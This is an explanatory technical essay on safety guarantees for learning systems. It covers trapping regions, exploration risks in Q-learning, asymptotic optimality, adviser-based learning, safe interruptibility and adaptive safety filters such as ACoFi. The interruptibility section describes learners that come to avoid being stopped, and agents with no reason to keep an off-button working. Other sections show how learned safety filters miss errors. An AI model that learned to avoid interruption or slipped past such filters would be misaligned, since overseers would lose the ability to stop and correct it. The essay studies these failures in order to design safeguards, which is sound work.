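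The method starts from a box whose sides express the limits the designer cares about, then checks whether the box is a trapping region. Testing every point is impossible, but checking the boundary is enough if the steps are small and F is continuous, because a sequence that leaves the box must pass close to the boundary. Learning must push each parameter down on the face where it is at its upper limit and up on the face where it is at its lower limit.

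A face still contains infinitely many points. The algorithm handles this with a number L, the Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly F can change from one point to another. It works as follows:

1. Evaluate F at the centre of the face. If learning pushes outwards there, or not at all, reject the box.
2. If the inward push at the centre exceeds L times half the diameter of the face, accept the whole face, since F cannot change sign over that distance.
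3. Otherwise, cut the face in half along its longest side and repeat the check on each half.

If every face passes, a formula gives a step size below which the guarantee holds. The computation grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so the method suits systems with few parameters. Czechowski and Oliehoek suggest that these could include a large pre-trained network in which only the last layer keeps learning.

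Their first example is a toy version of a generative adversarial network, a pair of models trained against each other. Each learner controls one number, ψ or θ, and the updates are

ψ ← ψ − γ(4ψ³ + εθ) and θ ← θ − γ(4θ³ − εψ)

When ε = 0.01, the algorithm certifies the square in which θ and ψ both lie between −0.1 and 0.1 for step sizes γ below 0.0046. On the face ψ = 0.1, each step lowers ψ by γ(0.004 + 0.01θ), which is at least 0.003γ because θ ≥ −0.1. The other three faces work the same way. Learning that starts near the only equilibrium, (0, 0), moves away from it and enters a cycle.

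At certified step sizes this cycle is so small (its radius is about 0.0003 when γ = 0.004) that many people would accept it as convergence to a small region. A different rule separates safety from convergence more clearly. Let a and b be learned numbers and R = a² + b², and let each step add 0.1[a(1 − R) − b] to a and 0.1[b(1 − R) + a] to b. A step from anywhere inside the disc of radius 1.5 lands less than 1.33 from the centre, so the disc is a trapping region. Unless learning starts exactly at the centre, it ends up circling at a radius of about 1.02, about once every 63 steps, and never converges.

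One of the reported certificates for the toy network also looks wrong. Czechowski and Oliehoek list the same square as a trapping region for ε = 0.04, with a step-size limit of 10⁻¹⁷. At the corner ψ = 0.1, θ = −0.1, the inward push on ψ is 0.004 − 0.004, exactly zero, so the strict condition fails. The 10⁻¹⁷ limit is probably a rounding error. This doesn't affect the mathematics, but a program that issues safety certificates has to control rounding errors.

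The second example is closer to a real governance problem. Four traffic-light controllers each divide a 60-second cycle between two directions, and each learns to reduce waiting at its own intersection. Czechowski and Oliehoek want every direction to get at least 20 seconds of green, so their box restricts each controller's split to between 20 and 40 seconds. They have no formula for F because the rewards come from a traffic simulator, so they test 125 points on each of the box's eight faces. Learning pushes inwards at every point tested. Four learning runs of 500 steps also stay inside the box.

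The paper concludes that learning can never leave the box, but sampling cannot establish this. A separate theorem in the paper turns samples into a proof if F changes slowly enough between them, but applying it requires a value of L, which nobody has for the simulator. The traffic result is good evidence for one fixed pattern of demand. A different pattern would change F and require a new check.

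### Where parameters end up and where they can never go

Let S be the set of parameter values at which the deployed system is safe. Convergence to a point in S means that the parameters stay in S from some time onwards, but usually nobody knows when that time is. If S contains a trapping region, parameters that start in that region stay in S at every step. The controller whose output reached 10 on its way to zero satisfies only the convergence claim. If S is the disc of radius 1.5, the rule that circles forever stays in S without converging.

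S is easy to describe for traffic lights, because the learned parameter is the green time itself. It is much harder to describe for a risk score. If the gate for directory deletions always kept its estimate between 0 and 0.05, it would approve every harmful request. An approval threshold is intermediate in difficulty. Confining it to a range limits the harm if someone has established the false-allow rate at every threshold in that range for the actions the agent will actually propose.

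The trapping-region theorem also assumes a fixed F without noise, whereas many governance components learn from individual labels. With a constant step of 0.01, 35 harmful labels in a row raise a risk estimate from 0.02 to 0.31. No range narrower than 0 to 1 can contain the estimate for every possible sequence of labels. A developer can keep the parameter within a chosen range by projection, which means clipping it to that range after each update. This works for any data and requires no theorem about the learning rule.

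The remaining work is to show that the whole range is safe, and testing each value separately may not be enough. In the run with the command at 16.1 radians per second, every gain the controller used before the loop became unstable would have kept the loop stable if held fixed.

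## Learning rules that converge only by trying every action

A developer who cannot show in advance that a range of behaviour is safe might let the system learn by trial and error. The gate for directory deletions did not need trial and error, because a reviewer labelled every request, including the ones the gate blocked. If a component gets feedback only on the actions it allows, it has to allow an action to learn about it. Reinforcement learning works this way, and the convergence theorem for Q-learning, one of its standard rules, requires the learner to try every action infinitely often, including harmful ones.

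### The exploration condition

Q-learning keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The entry estimates the total future reward from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards, with rewards shrinking by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. When action a leads from s to s′ and earns reward r, the entry changes as follows:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + step size × (r + γ × largest entry for s′ − old Q(s, a))

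This is the Robbins and Monro learning rule again, with one copy for each table entry. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), list the standard conditions for convergence: finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and step sizes for each entry that shrink neither too fast nor too slowly. If the agent also tries every action in every state infinitely often, the table converges to the correct values with probability 1.

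The last condition is there because an entry changes only when the agent takes that action in that state. If the agent stops after ten tries, any error left by those ten noisy observations is permanent. The agent may then never take the best action again because its early results happened to be poor, and the error spreads to the entries for earlier states, which depend on this one.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. This excludes environments where harm can be irreversible. For example, an agent that has deleted the only copy of somebody's work cannot return to the state before the deletion. Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge that convergence to the optimal value makes sense only under this assumption or a similar one. The theorem therefore does not apply where some actions are irreversible, even if the agent explores everything. Developers can still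 use the same exploration schedules in those environments, and the resulting harm is easy to calculate.

### The cost of repeated trials

Suppose an action destroys the system with probability 0.01 each time the agent tries it. The chance of surviving n tries is 0.99ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows. Any schedule that would have the agent try the action infinitely often therefore destroys the system with probability 1, and the schedule affects only how long that takes.

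The table compares three schedules. The expected number of tries is for an agent that survives long enough to make them.

| Chance of trying the action at step t | Expected tries in a million steps | Survival after a million steps | Survival in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0 |
| 1/t | 14 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 1/t² | 1.6 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Under the 1/t schedule, survival after T steps is close to T^(−0.01), which tends to zero but takes about 10³⁰ steps to fall to one half. Under the 1/t² schedule, survival never drops below 0.98, but half of all runs never try the action again after the first step. With probability 1, a run tries the action only finitely many times, so the convergence theorem no longer applies.

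The 13% chance of destruction over a million steps comes from one dangerous action in one state. The exploration condition applies to every state separately. If 100 states each have such an action and the agent tries each of those actions only five times, its chance of survival is 0.7%.

The agent also cannot learn about the danger from its own history. The action has never destroyed an agent that is still running, so an agent using only its own records would estimate the risk as zero. It would need data from a simulator or from other copies of itself that failed.

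### Asymptotic optimality

The conflict also arises outside Q-learning. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a much more general result about agents that learn to act optimally in any environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the value of its policy approaches the best available value with probability 1. Value is expected discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

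This definition compares the agent with the best policy from its current position. An agent that has fallen into a trap therefore counts as optimal if no policy could do better from inside the trap.

The theorem's other premise, the No Heaven Assumption, is that the agent's value does not approach 1 in the true environment, so the agent never reaches a situation where rewards stay near their maximum for ever. It follows that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed k-step course of action would cause the event with probability at least ε. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation.

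The proof compares the real environment with an imaginary one. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only n times in a situation that keeps recurring. The imaginary environment is identical until try n + 1, after which every reward is the maximum. The agent's experience is the same in both environments, so it never makes the extra try and never gets the maximum value of 1, which contradicts optimality in the imaginary environment. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every computable course of action infinitely often. If each try of one of them has probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n tries falls like (1 − ε)ⁿ.

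Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that are optimal only in the long-run average. They also note that both results hold for all existing asymptotically optimal agents, whether or not the No Heaven Assumption is true.

The premise about optimality is very demanding, and many learners don't meet it. An agent that explores at rate 1/t can miss features of the environment that appear only once every 2ᵗ steps. A Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward may stop exploring altogether. In one example, a familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 at each step, while another gives nothing at first and may start giving 1 at an unknown time, or never. Trying the uncertain action is worthwhile at the start. If the agent tries it again at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a reward is only 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, against 0.5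 for the familiar action. The agent therefore stops exploring and loses any guarantee of finding the best action, though stopping could keep it alive in a dangerous environment.

An event becoming inaccessible is not always bad either. Cohen and colleagues accept that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it cannot destroy itself. An external gate that always blocks a dangerous action would also make the event inaccessible, and might do little harm if nobody needs the action. The theorem does not specify when the destruction would happen, and it could come long after the system's working life. The theorem is mainly useful as a warning to designers who treat asymptotic optimality as a goal.

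### Asymptotic safety and trusted advisers

*Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* argues that even an agent that learns human values correctly cannot be safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1. Some set of observations would convince such an agent that everyone would be better off dead, and there is a tiny but positive chance that cosmic rays will write those observations into its memory by flipping bits. The post argues that the agent should still be safe in the limit, because the share of flipped bits settles at a very small value that a competent learner should tolerate.

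This argument rules out a guarantee that the failure never happens, but not a guarantee that it happens with probability at most p over N steps. One commenter raised a similar objection and proposed bounding the probability that the agent is far from optimal at a given time. The expectation of safety in the limit also depends on the agent's evidence growing. If a fixed number of flipped bits were always enough to mislead the agent, and flips continued at a steady rate, the failure would eventually happen with probability 1.

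Another commenter replied that delegative reinforcement learning "is safe not just asymptotically". *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) begins with two possible worlds. In one, action a gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action b leads permanently to a state with a reward of 0. In the other, the actions are swapped. If an agent doesn't know which world it is in, its first exploratory move may be a fatal mistake, so it needs outside knowledge.

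Kosoy's agent gets this knowledge from an adviser. At each step, the agent either acts or delegates, and when it delegates, it observes the adviser's action and the result. The theorem assumes that the adviser never enters a trap, meaning it never takes an action that reduces the best achievable long-term reward. The adviser must also choose an optimal action with some minimum probability.

The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing both the world and the adviser's behaviour. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed interval. It delegates an action to the adviser if any remaining hypothesis implies that the adviser would never take the planned action in that state. It discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a cut-off η. The agent can avoid trying most of the dangerous actions because the adviser's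 behaviour gives it evidence about which actions are safe.

The resulting bound is on regret, which is how far the agent's expected reward falls short of the optimal policy's, counted from the first step. Kosoy scales regret to lie between 0 and 1. If the planning horizon grows by a factor of 10,000, the bound falls by a factor of 10, and the number of delegations grows by about the same factor.

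Regret, unlike asymptotic optimality, penalises an agent for entering a trap. If regret is at most 0.01, and entering a trap early would lose the agent half of the total reward, the chance of doing so is at most about 2%. Part of the remaining risk is that the agent discards the true hypothesis, which happens with probability at most ηN if all hypotheses start out equally likely.

However, the guarantee may require a very long horizon. With 100 hypotheses, 10 actions and an adviser who picks an optimal action at least 10% of the time, the bound on regret stays above 1, and so is uninformative, until the horizon reaches about 10¹⁴ steps. This assumes the theorem's unspecified constant is 1. The analysis also covers only finitely many states and actions, assumes the true hypothesis is among those considered, and requires the designer to fix the horizon in advance.

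The assumption about the adviser may be harder to meet than any of these. A reviewer who can't tell which directories have backups would sometimes approve a fatal deletion, so they would not qualify as an adviser. Even a perfect adviser would protect only what the reward measures, because Kosoy defines traps by lost reward.

Commenters on the post disagreed about whether such results could extend to the real world. The defender of delegative learning suggested assuming that the adviser never strays too far from the best course for the agent to return to it in reasonable time. A critic answered that returning is usually impossible in the real world. The defender replied that most reasonable-looking actions have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption could hold approximately.

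Cohen and colleagues propose Mentee, an agent for general environments that explores only by handing control to a mentor, which it does more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that the chance of Mentee handing over control goes to zero and that it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. This is another guarantee in the limit, and they state that it does not cover the agent's overall safety, because Mentee may generalise badly and destroy itself when acting alone.

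In a test of Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid, each cell had a 20% chance of holding a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps and earned more on average than its mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

### Safe interruptibility

A human operator can also intervene by stopping the agent, but the agent may learn from being stopped. In Orseau and Armstrong's example, a robot receives a reward of 1 for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Going outside yields an average reward of only 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

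Orseau and Armstrong define safe interruptibility to rule out this kind of bias. When an operator presses the button, the agent temporarily follows an interruption policy, such as standing still. A learning agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still converges to the one that would be optimal without interruptions. This must hold for any interruption policy and any rule for when to interrupt, as long as the chance that a pressed button works can rise to 1 over time.

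Q-learning has this property because its update uses the largest entry for the next state, whatever the agent does there. An interruption changes the agent's action, but the update still uses the largest entry. Sarsa, a closely related rule, uses the entry for the action the agent takes next, so interruptions affect what it learns.

A two-state example shows the difference. In state 1, action a gives a reward of 1 and leads to state 2, while action b gives 0.9 and stays in state 1. In state 2, action a gives a reward of 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take b, which gives 0. With γ = 0.5 and no interruptions, always taking a is optimal and has value 2.

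Suppose both learners start with the correct values for this case, and interruptions then succeed 90% of the time in state 2. Q-learning's target for taking a in state 1 stays at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Sarsa's target is 2 without an interruption and 1.5 with one, or 1.55 on average. That is below b's value of 1.9, so Sarsa begins to prefer staying in state 1, where nobody interrupts it.

Orseau and Armstrong show that a simple change to Sarsa makes it safely interruptible. They suggest that Sarsa and Q-learning differ in this respect because Sarsa learns about the policy it is following, while Q-learning learns about another policy. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) finds that this distinction does not predict the outcome in general. One version of Sarsa learns about the policy it follows but ends up behaving like Q-learning.

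The proof for Q-learning also depends on the exploration condition. If the button always worked in some state, the agent could never try other actions there, so the theorem requires it to ignore the button sometimes. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules, the agent ignores a pressed button with probability 1/√n on its n-th visit to a state. If someone presses the button on every visit, the agent ignores about 200 of the first 10,000 presses. The chance that it ignores the button and also picks an action at random is 1/n, as in the schedule that slowly destroyed the system above. Scaling these probabilities down delays the harm, but their sum must remain infinite. The proof avoids irreversible harm by assuming that the agent can always return to any state.

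Safe interruptibility therefore covers one specific failure, a learned bias against interruptions, and only in the limit. It assumes the reward function is correct, and it doesn't ensure that anyone presses the button in time or that the interruption policy is safe. Because the agent learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again, it also has no reason to keep the button working. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, classes the property as one subproblem of corrigibility, the broader aim of building agents that let people correct design mistakes. Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018), in *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that when an adversary can create dangerous situations, designers also have to balance the chance that the agent follows the optimal policy in the limit against the chance that it escapes the danger.

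### A learned threshold for monitoring patients

*Safe Learning of Adaptive Control Policies for Remote Patient Monitoring* (Tamizholi, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) proves separate theorems about convergence and about the time before it. In the paper's model, a patient's health is a whole number from 0 to H. A patient who reaches 0, the critical state, leaves the service and needs emergency care. In each period, the service chooses ordinary or intensive monitoring, and the patient's health moves up or down by one. Intensive monitoring gives a better chance of improvement but is more burdensome. Under suitable conditions, the best policy is to monitor patients intensively when their health is at or below a threshold.

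The service has to learn four numbers, the chance of improvement and the cost under each kind of monitoring. It estimates each with a running average that starts from a prior guess, which counts as n₀ observations. At the start of each epoch, which might last a month, it computes the best threshold for its current estimates.

Two limits, h_low and h_high, determine when the service explores. If the computed threshold lies between them, the service uses it unchanged. A threshold below h_low would produce too little data on intensive monitoring, so in epoch k the service raises it to h_low with probability ρ_k. It lowers a threshold above h_high to h_high with the same probability, to collect data on ordinary monitoring.

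These limits are weaker than projection, because the service uses an out-of-range threshold whenever it doesn't explore. In the simulations, ρ_k falls as the inverse cube root of k, so if the threshold computed from the estimates were still below h_low in epoch 1,000, the service would use it about 90% of the time.

In the simulations, a patient at health 1 has an 80% chance of becoming critical in the next period under ordinary monitoring and a 45% chance under intensive monitoring. Q-learning would have to choose ordinary monitoring for such patients infinitely often. Tamizholi and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the four numbers are the same at every health level, so the service can learn them from healthier patients. If fragile patients respond differently, the estimates could be wrong for them.

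In the convergence proof, the exploration probabilities sum to infinity, so the service uses both kinds of monitoring infinitely often and the four estimates converge to their true values. Since the threshold is a whole number, all estimates close enough to the true values give the same optimal threshold, h*, provided there is no tie. The deployed threshold is therefore exactly h* from some epoch onwards, as long as h* lies between the two limits.

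That is stronger than ordinary convergence, but the theorem does not bound when that epoch arrives. It also relies on an endless supply of patients. When a patient reaches the critical state, service for that patient ends and the learner moves on to the next. Kosoy similarly criticises theorems about learning in repeated episodes for not treating entry into a trap as fatal.

The safety theorem covers every epoch, including the first. With probability at least 1 − δ, the deployed threshold never falls below h*. For this to hold, each prior guess must err on the side of caution by at least a margin Δ, for example by overstating the benefit of intensive monitoring. The optimal threshold must also respond to each of the four numbers in the expected direction, and n₀ must be at least

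σ² ln(4/δ) / (2ε(Δ + ε))

where σ² measures the noise and ε is an error in the estimates small enough to leave the optimal threshold unchanged. With σ² = 0.25, Δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and δ = 5%, the prior guesses need the weight of about 913 observations.

Tamizholi and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each of several values of n₀, with an optimal threshold of 12 and a starting threshold of 16. The table gives the number of runs in which the threshold fell too low in at least one epoch.

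| Prior weight n₀ | Runs with a threshold below 12 | Runs with a threshold below 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82 | 38 |
| 100 | 50 | 1 |
| 200 | 25 | 0 |
| 500 | 6 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The convergence theorem applies equally to every row, but the differences between rows matter to patients. At the simulated probabilities, a patient at health 12 takes an average of about 529 periods to become critical if the threshold stays at 12, 411 if it stays at 11, and 317 if it stays at 10. Observing no violations in 100 runs is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 3%. The simulations set the prior cost of ordinary monitoring equal to its true value, omitting the required margin, although the proof would work without it there.

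The theorem guarantees patients a threshold at least as protective as h*, which balances the burden of monitoring against the harm of becoming critical. Tamizholi and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real patient data. A clinic could use the guarantee only if it knew, before the service collected any data, that all four prior guesses err on the side of caution and by how much.

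## A safety filter that learns its own threshold

The clinic's guarantee depended on guesses made before any data arrived. A safety filter can instead correct its threshold while the system runs. Before an agent acts, the filter computes a safety value for the state the action would lead to. If that value is below the threshold, the filter takes a backup action instead. In control theory, such a filter keeps the system safe forever if the safety value is exact. A value learned from data contains errors, and an adaptive threshold is one way to compensate for them.

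### Forward invariance

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, give the standard definition of the safety value. A margin l(z) is negative if the system has failed in state z and positive otherwise. The safety value V(z) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it starts in z and always acts as safely as possible. A negative value therefore means that failure is unavoidable. The value satisfies

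V(z) = min{l(z), highest V(next state) over all actions}

The filter lets the proposed action through if V(next state) is above a threshold δ, which is zero or higher. Otherwise it takes the action whose next state has the highest V.

A set of states is *forward invariant* if a system that starts in the set never leaves it. With an exact V, the states where V ≥ 0 are forward invariant. If V(z) is at least 0, both terms in the minimum are too, so the system has not failed and some action leads to another state with V ≥ 0. The filter takes either such an action or a proposed action whose next value is above δ. V therefore stays at or above 0 at the next step and, by the same reasoning, at every later step, regardless of how the agent behind the filter learns. The argument is the same as for trapping regions, except that this set contains states of the machine instead of learned parameters.

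For example, a car heading for a wall at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 m/s², needs 25 metres to stop. Its safety value is therefore the distance to the wall minus 25 metres. A filter with δ = 0 lets the car drive on until about 25 metres remain and then brakes, and the car stops just short of the wall.

Suppose the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car at only 5 m/s². The car needs 40 metres to stop, but the filter still assumes the old deceleration and brakes 25 metres from the wall. The car hits the wall at about 12 metres per second. A threshold of 15 instead of 0 would have prevented the crash. A large enough threshold can therefore make up for a wrong value function, but it is difficult to know how large it has to be.

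A learned value function can be wrong for several reasons. Robots that work from camera images often use a world model. This network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts the next latent state. Developers train V on the world model's predictions, so V inherits its errors. They usually learn the margin l from examples too. Two different real situations can also share a latent state.

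Training also changes the equation. To make learning stable, developers replace the equation for V with a discounted version:

V(z) = (1 − ρ)l(z) + ρ min{l(z), highest V(next state)}

where ρ is slightly below 1. Even an exact solution of this equation can be positive in a doomed state. Suppose the margin will stay at 10 for 50 steps and then fall to −1 whatever the system does. The true safety value is −1, but with ρ = 0.98 the discounted value is about 6. It drops below 0.1 only when five steps remain.

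### How ACoFi sets its threshold

In April 2026, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, proposed Adaptive Conformal Filtering, or ACoFi. It keeps the learned value function and adjusts the threshold according to how much that function has recently overestimated safety. The filter uses Q(y, u), the learned value of taking action u in latent state y, and V(y) is the highest Q available in y. At each step, ACoFi does the following:

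1. It observes the new latent state and computes a target R for the previous action, using the right-hand side of the discounted equation with the V of the state that actually followed.
2. It computes the score max(Q − R, 0), which is the amount by which Q overestimated the target. Underestimates count as zero.
3. It records an error if the score exceeds the current allowance q.
4. It updates a number α_t by the rule α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − error), where α is the target error rate, γ is a step size, and the error is 1 or 0.
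5. It sets the new allowance q to the (1 − α_{t+1}) quantile of all past scores. If α_{t+1} is 0.2, for example, about 80% of past scores are at or below q.
6. It uses the task policy's action if its Q is at least q + ρε + (1 − ρ)l, where ε is a small safety margin. Otherwise it uses the learned backup policy.

An error lowers α_t, which raises q and makes the filter more cautious. If α_t falls close to zero, q becomes infinite and the backup policy takes over. If α_t rises above 1, q becomes zero.

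With l = 3, ρ = 0.98 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.158 plus q. A proposed action with a Q of 0.5 passes if q is 0, but the filter blocks it if recent overestimates have raised q to 0.4.

### The bound of Gibbs and Candès

The update in step 4 comes from *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021). Ordinary conformal prediction gives each prediction a set that contains the true answer with a chosen probability, say 99%. It calibrates the size of the set on past data and assumes that old and new data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Data from a moving robot violate this assumption because each state depends on the last. Gibbs and Candès drop the assumption and adjust α_t after each prediction, based on whether the set contained the true answer.

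Their guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T steps,

α_{T+1} = α₁ + γ × (αT − number of errors)

so that

error rate − α = (α₁ − α_{T+1})/(γT)

It remains to show that α_{T+1} cannot go far. If α_t falls below 0, the method outputs a set containing every possible answer, so the next step cannot be an error and α_t rises. If α_t exceeds 1, the method outputs an empty set, so the next step must be an error and α_t falls. One update moves α_t by less than γ, so it always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. The error rate therefore differs from α by at most

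(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT)

The proof makes no assumption about the data, so it holds even if the data come from an adversary. With α = α₁ = 0.01 and γ = 0.005, the bound is about 0.2 after 1,000 steps and 0.002 after 100,000.

A bound of 0.2 around a target of 0.01 would allow 209 errors in the first 1,000 steps. The same algebra gives a much tighter upper limit on errors, which is the limit that matters for safety. Too many errors push α_t down, and it cannot go below −γ, so the number of errors is at most αT + (α₁ + γ)/γ, which here is 10 + 3 = 13. The 0.2 comes from the opposite case, in which errors are too rare and α_t drifts up towards 1.

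### When the errors happen

All 13 errors could happen in a row, because α_t builds up over a long period without errors. Each step without an error raises α_t by 0.00005, and each error lowers it by 0.00495. After 1,000 steps without an error, α_t can be 0.06, and the next 13 steps can then all be errors before the method falls back on the set of all answers.

Long-run coverage is also a weak guarantee because it doesn't require good predictions. A filter that didn't use its sensors and made a mistake on every hundredth step would have a 1% error rate. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) changes how the prediction sets are built and still keeps the guarantee, because the proof uses only the sequence of hits and misses and how the sets grow or shrink with α_t.

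In practice the errors need not cluster. Gibbs and Candès predicted the volatility of 12 stocks with a target coverage of 90%. Coverage over windows of 500 trading days varied about as much as it would for independent coin flips, even during the 2008 financial crisis. But a theorem about short periods needs more assumptions. Their theorem assumed that the amount of change was known, that the data came from a hidden Markov model (a process driven by an unseen state) and that the prediction model was never refitted. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) drops those three assumptions but still requires the distribution of scores to be reasonably smooth.

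Controlling the long-run error rate too tightly also makes the error rate at each step less accurate. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, analyse a closely related version that updates the score threshold directly. A constant step size again keeps the threshold from settling, so the chance of an error at each step fluctuates even if the data are independent and their distribution never changes. They prove that some loss of per-step accuracy is unavoidable for any method that forces the long-run error rate towards its target faster than 1/√T, as constant steps do at a rate of 1/T. At 1/√T or slower, a method can satisfy the long-run constraint on all data and, if the data are independent, match the per-step accuracy of ordinary conformal prediction up to a constant factor.

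The more basic problem for a safety filter is that one error can destroy the system and end the run. The bound counts a crash as one error in T steps and assumes that the remaining steps still happen. If each violation has a 1% chance of destroying the system, like the dangerous action in the exploration example, a filter that exactly meets a 20% target over 1,000 steps allows 200 violations, and the system has a 13% chance of surviving them.

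### What ACoFi's own theorem bounds

ACoFi's Theorem 2 concerns a lower bound on the next safety value,

B = (Q − q − (1 − ρ)l)/ρ

which the filter can compute before acting. According to the theorem, V(next state) is at least B on a share of at least 1 − α of all steps, up to a term that shrinks like 1/T. The proof is short. The target R is at most (1 − ρ)l + ρV(next state), so whenever V(next state) falls below B, Q exceeds R by more than q and the filter records an error. Violations of the bound therefore cannot outnumber errors.

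Corollary 1 applies this to the switching rule. The filter permits a task action only if B is at least ε, so the next value can fall below ε only on an error. Over the whole history, the share of steps on which a task action violates V ≥ ε is at most α + o(1), where o(1) tends to zero.

This differs from the bound of Gibbs and Candès in two ways. First, their bound is two-sided, but only the upper half holds for ACoFi. When α_t exceeds 1, ACoFi sets q to 0 instead of using an empty set, so a score of 0 still doesn't count as an error and α_t can keep rising. With the settings Huriot and colleagues use (α = 0.2 and γ = 0.05), a filter that starts at α₁ = 0.2 and makes no errors for 400 steps reaches α_t = 4.2. It could then make about 80 errors in a row before q rose above 0. Capping α_t at 1 would prevent this without weakening the upper half of the bound.

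Second, ACoFi controls the learned safety value. Huriot and colleagues call the result a soft safety guarantee and state that it does not certify the backup policy. They expect errors in the learned value to correlate with real changes in safety, which would make the filter more cautious as danger grows. They also point out that the system may still recover when the learned value is negative.

However, the theorem does not support the last step of the corollary, where Huriot and colleagues conclude that at least 1 − α of the steps *using the task policy* will satisfy the constraint. The theorem averages over all steps, including those on which the backup policy acts, so the violations could be concentrated among the task steps. In one of their experiments with α = 0.2, the backup policy acted on 424 of 1,000 steps. The theorem would allow about 200 violations among the other 576, or 35%.

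### ACoFi's experiments

The first experiment used a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. A simple controller drove it to a goal, ignoring two obstacles. The filter used an overhead view of the scene and had learned its value function under normal conditions. In the tests, Huriot and colleagues also varied the speed, the steering or both at random, by up to 100%. They compared ACoFi with a filter with a fixed threshold of 0.1, over 16 runs of about 600 steps each.

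In normal conditions, the learned value fell below the threshold on an average of 15 steps per run without a filter, 1.2 with the fixed filter and none with ACoFi. With both speed and steering disturbed, the averages were 17.8, 3.4 and 2.4. The car reached all its goals in every run. ACoFi used the backup policy on 22 to 26 steps per run, compared with 10 to 18 for the fixed filter.

The improvement is real on this measure, but the theorem doesn't explain it, because a 20% target would allow about 120 violations per run and the unfiltered car already had fewer than 20.

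The second experiment was harder. A car with two driven wheels had to reach a series of goals among fixed and movable obstacles, again using only images. Each policy made 25 runs of 1,000 steps, with these averages per run:

| Policy | Steps with unsafe learned value | Steps using backup | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
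| ACoFi, α = 0.5 | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.2 | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

ACoFi had far fewer unsafe steps than the fixed filter while intervening about as often. The car reached about 80% fewer goals with either filter than without one. Huriot and colleagues report learned safety values in their tables but do not give the number of collisions with obstacles.

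### An error signal that stays at zero

The car approaching a wall shows why the learned value might be a poor guide. Until it brakes, the car moves exactly as predicted, so its learned value falls by the expected amount at each step, Q matches the target, and the score is zero (ignoring the discount). The first error appears when the car brakes and slows less than predicted, and by then it cannot stop in time.

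Cao and Bansal found a similar failure when they tested ACoFi on a simulated car that entered a slippery area and sped up by half. Their world model had not been trained on such an area. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered it, the threshold did not adapt, and the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal explain that the score compares Q with a target that depends on the same learned value function, so the two can match even when both are wrong.

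Their alternative compares the world model's prediction with the latent state inferred from the next image. It uses adaptive conformal inference to choose a radius around the prediction, then takes the lowest safety value within that radius. In the slippery area, the prediction error rose at once, and the filter steered the car away in time.

Cao and Bansal also tested the filters in 480 runs on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the throw was unexpectedly forceful, ACoFi prevented few failures, while their filter prevented most. When the images arrived late, the best competing filter prevented half as many failures as theirs. These comparisons come from the developers of a rival method, using their own world models, but ACoFi's zero score in the slippery area illustrates a weakness that follows from its design.

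Cao and Bansal state that their method provides no formal safety guarantee. Their theorem bounds how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the robot's settings and a run of 150 steps (ten seconds), the bound is about 56% of steps, and it holds with a probability of at least 75%. The theorem assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may stop being true when the filter intervenes.

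### From an average budget to a limit on each action

Constrained reinforcement learning has the same gap between averages and single actions. It maximises expected reward while keeping the expected total cost of an episode below a budget B. A common method subtracts the cost from the reward, multiplied by a penalty weight w, and adjusts the weight after each episode:

new w = max(0, old w + step size × (cost − B))

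Adding up these updates shows that the average cost over T episodes exceeds the budget B by at most (final w − initial w)/(step size × T). If the weight w converges, this bound tends to zero, so the average cost ends up within the budget. Convergence doesn't limit the cost of any particular episode. With a budget of 1, an agent could have no cost in 99 episodes and a cost of 100 in the next.

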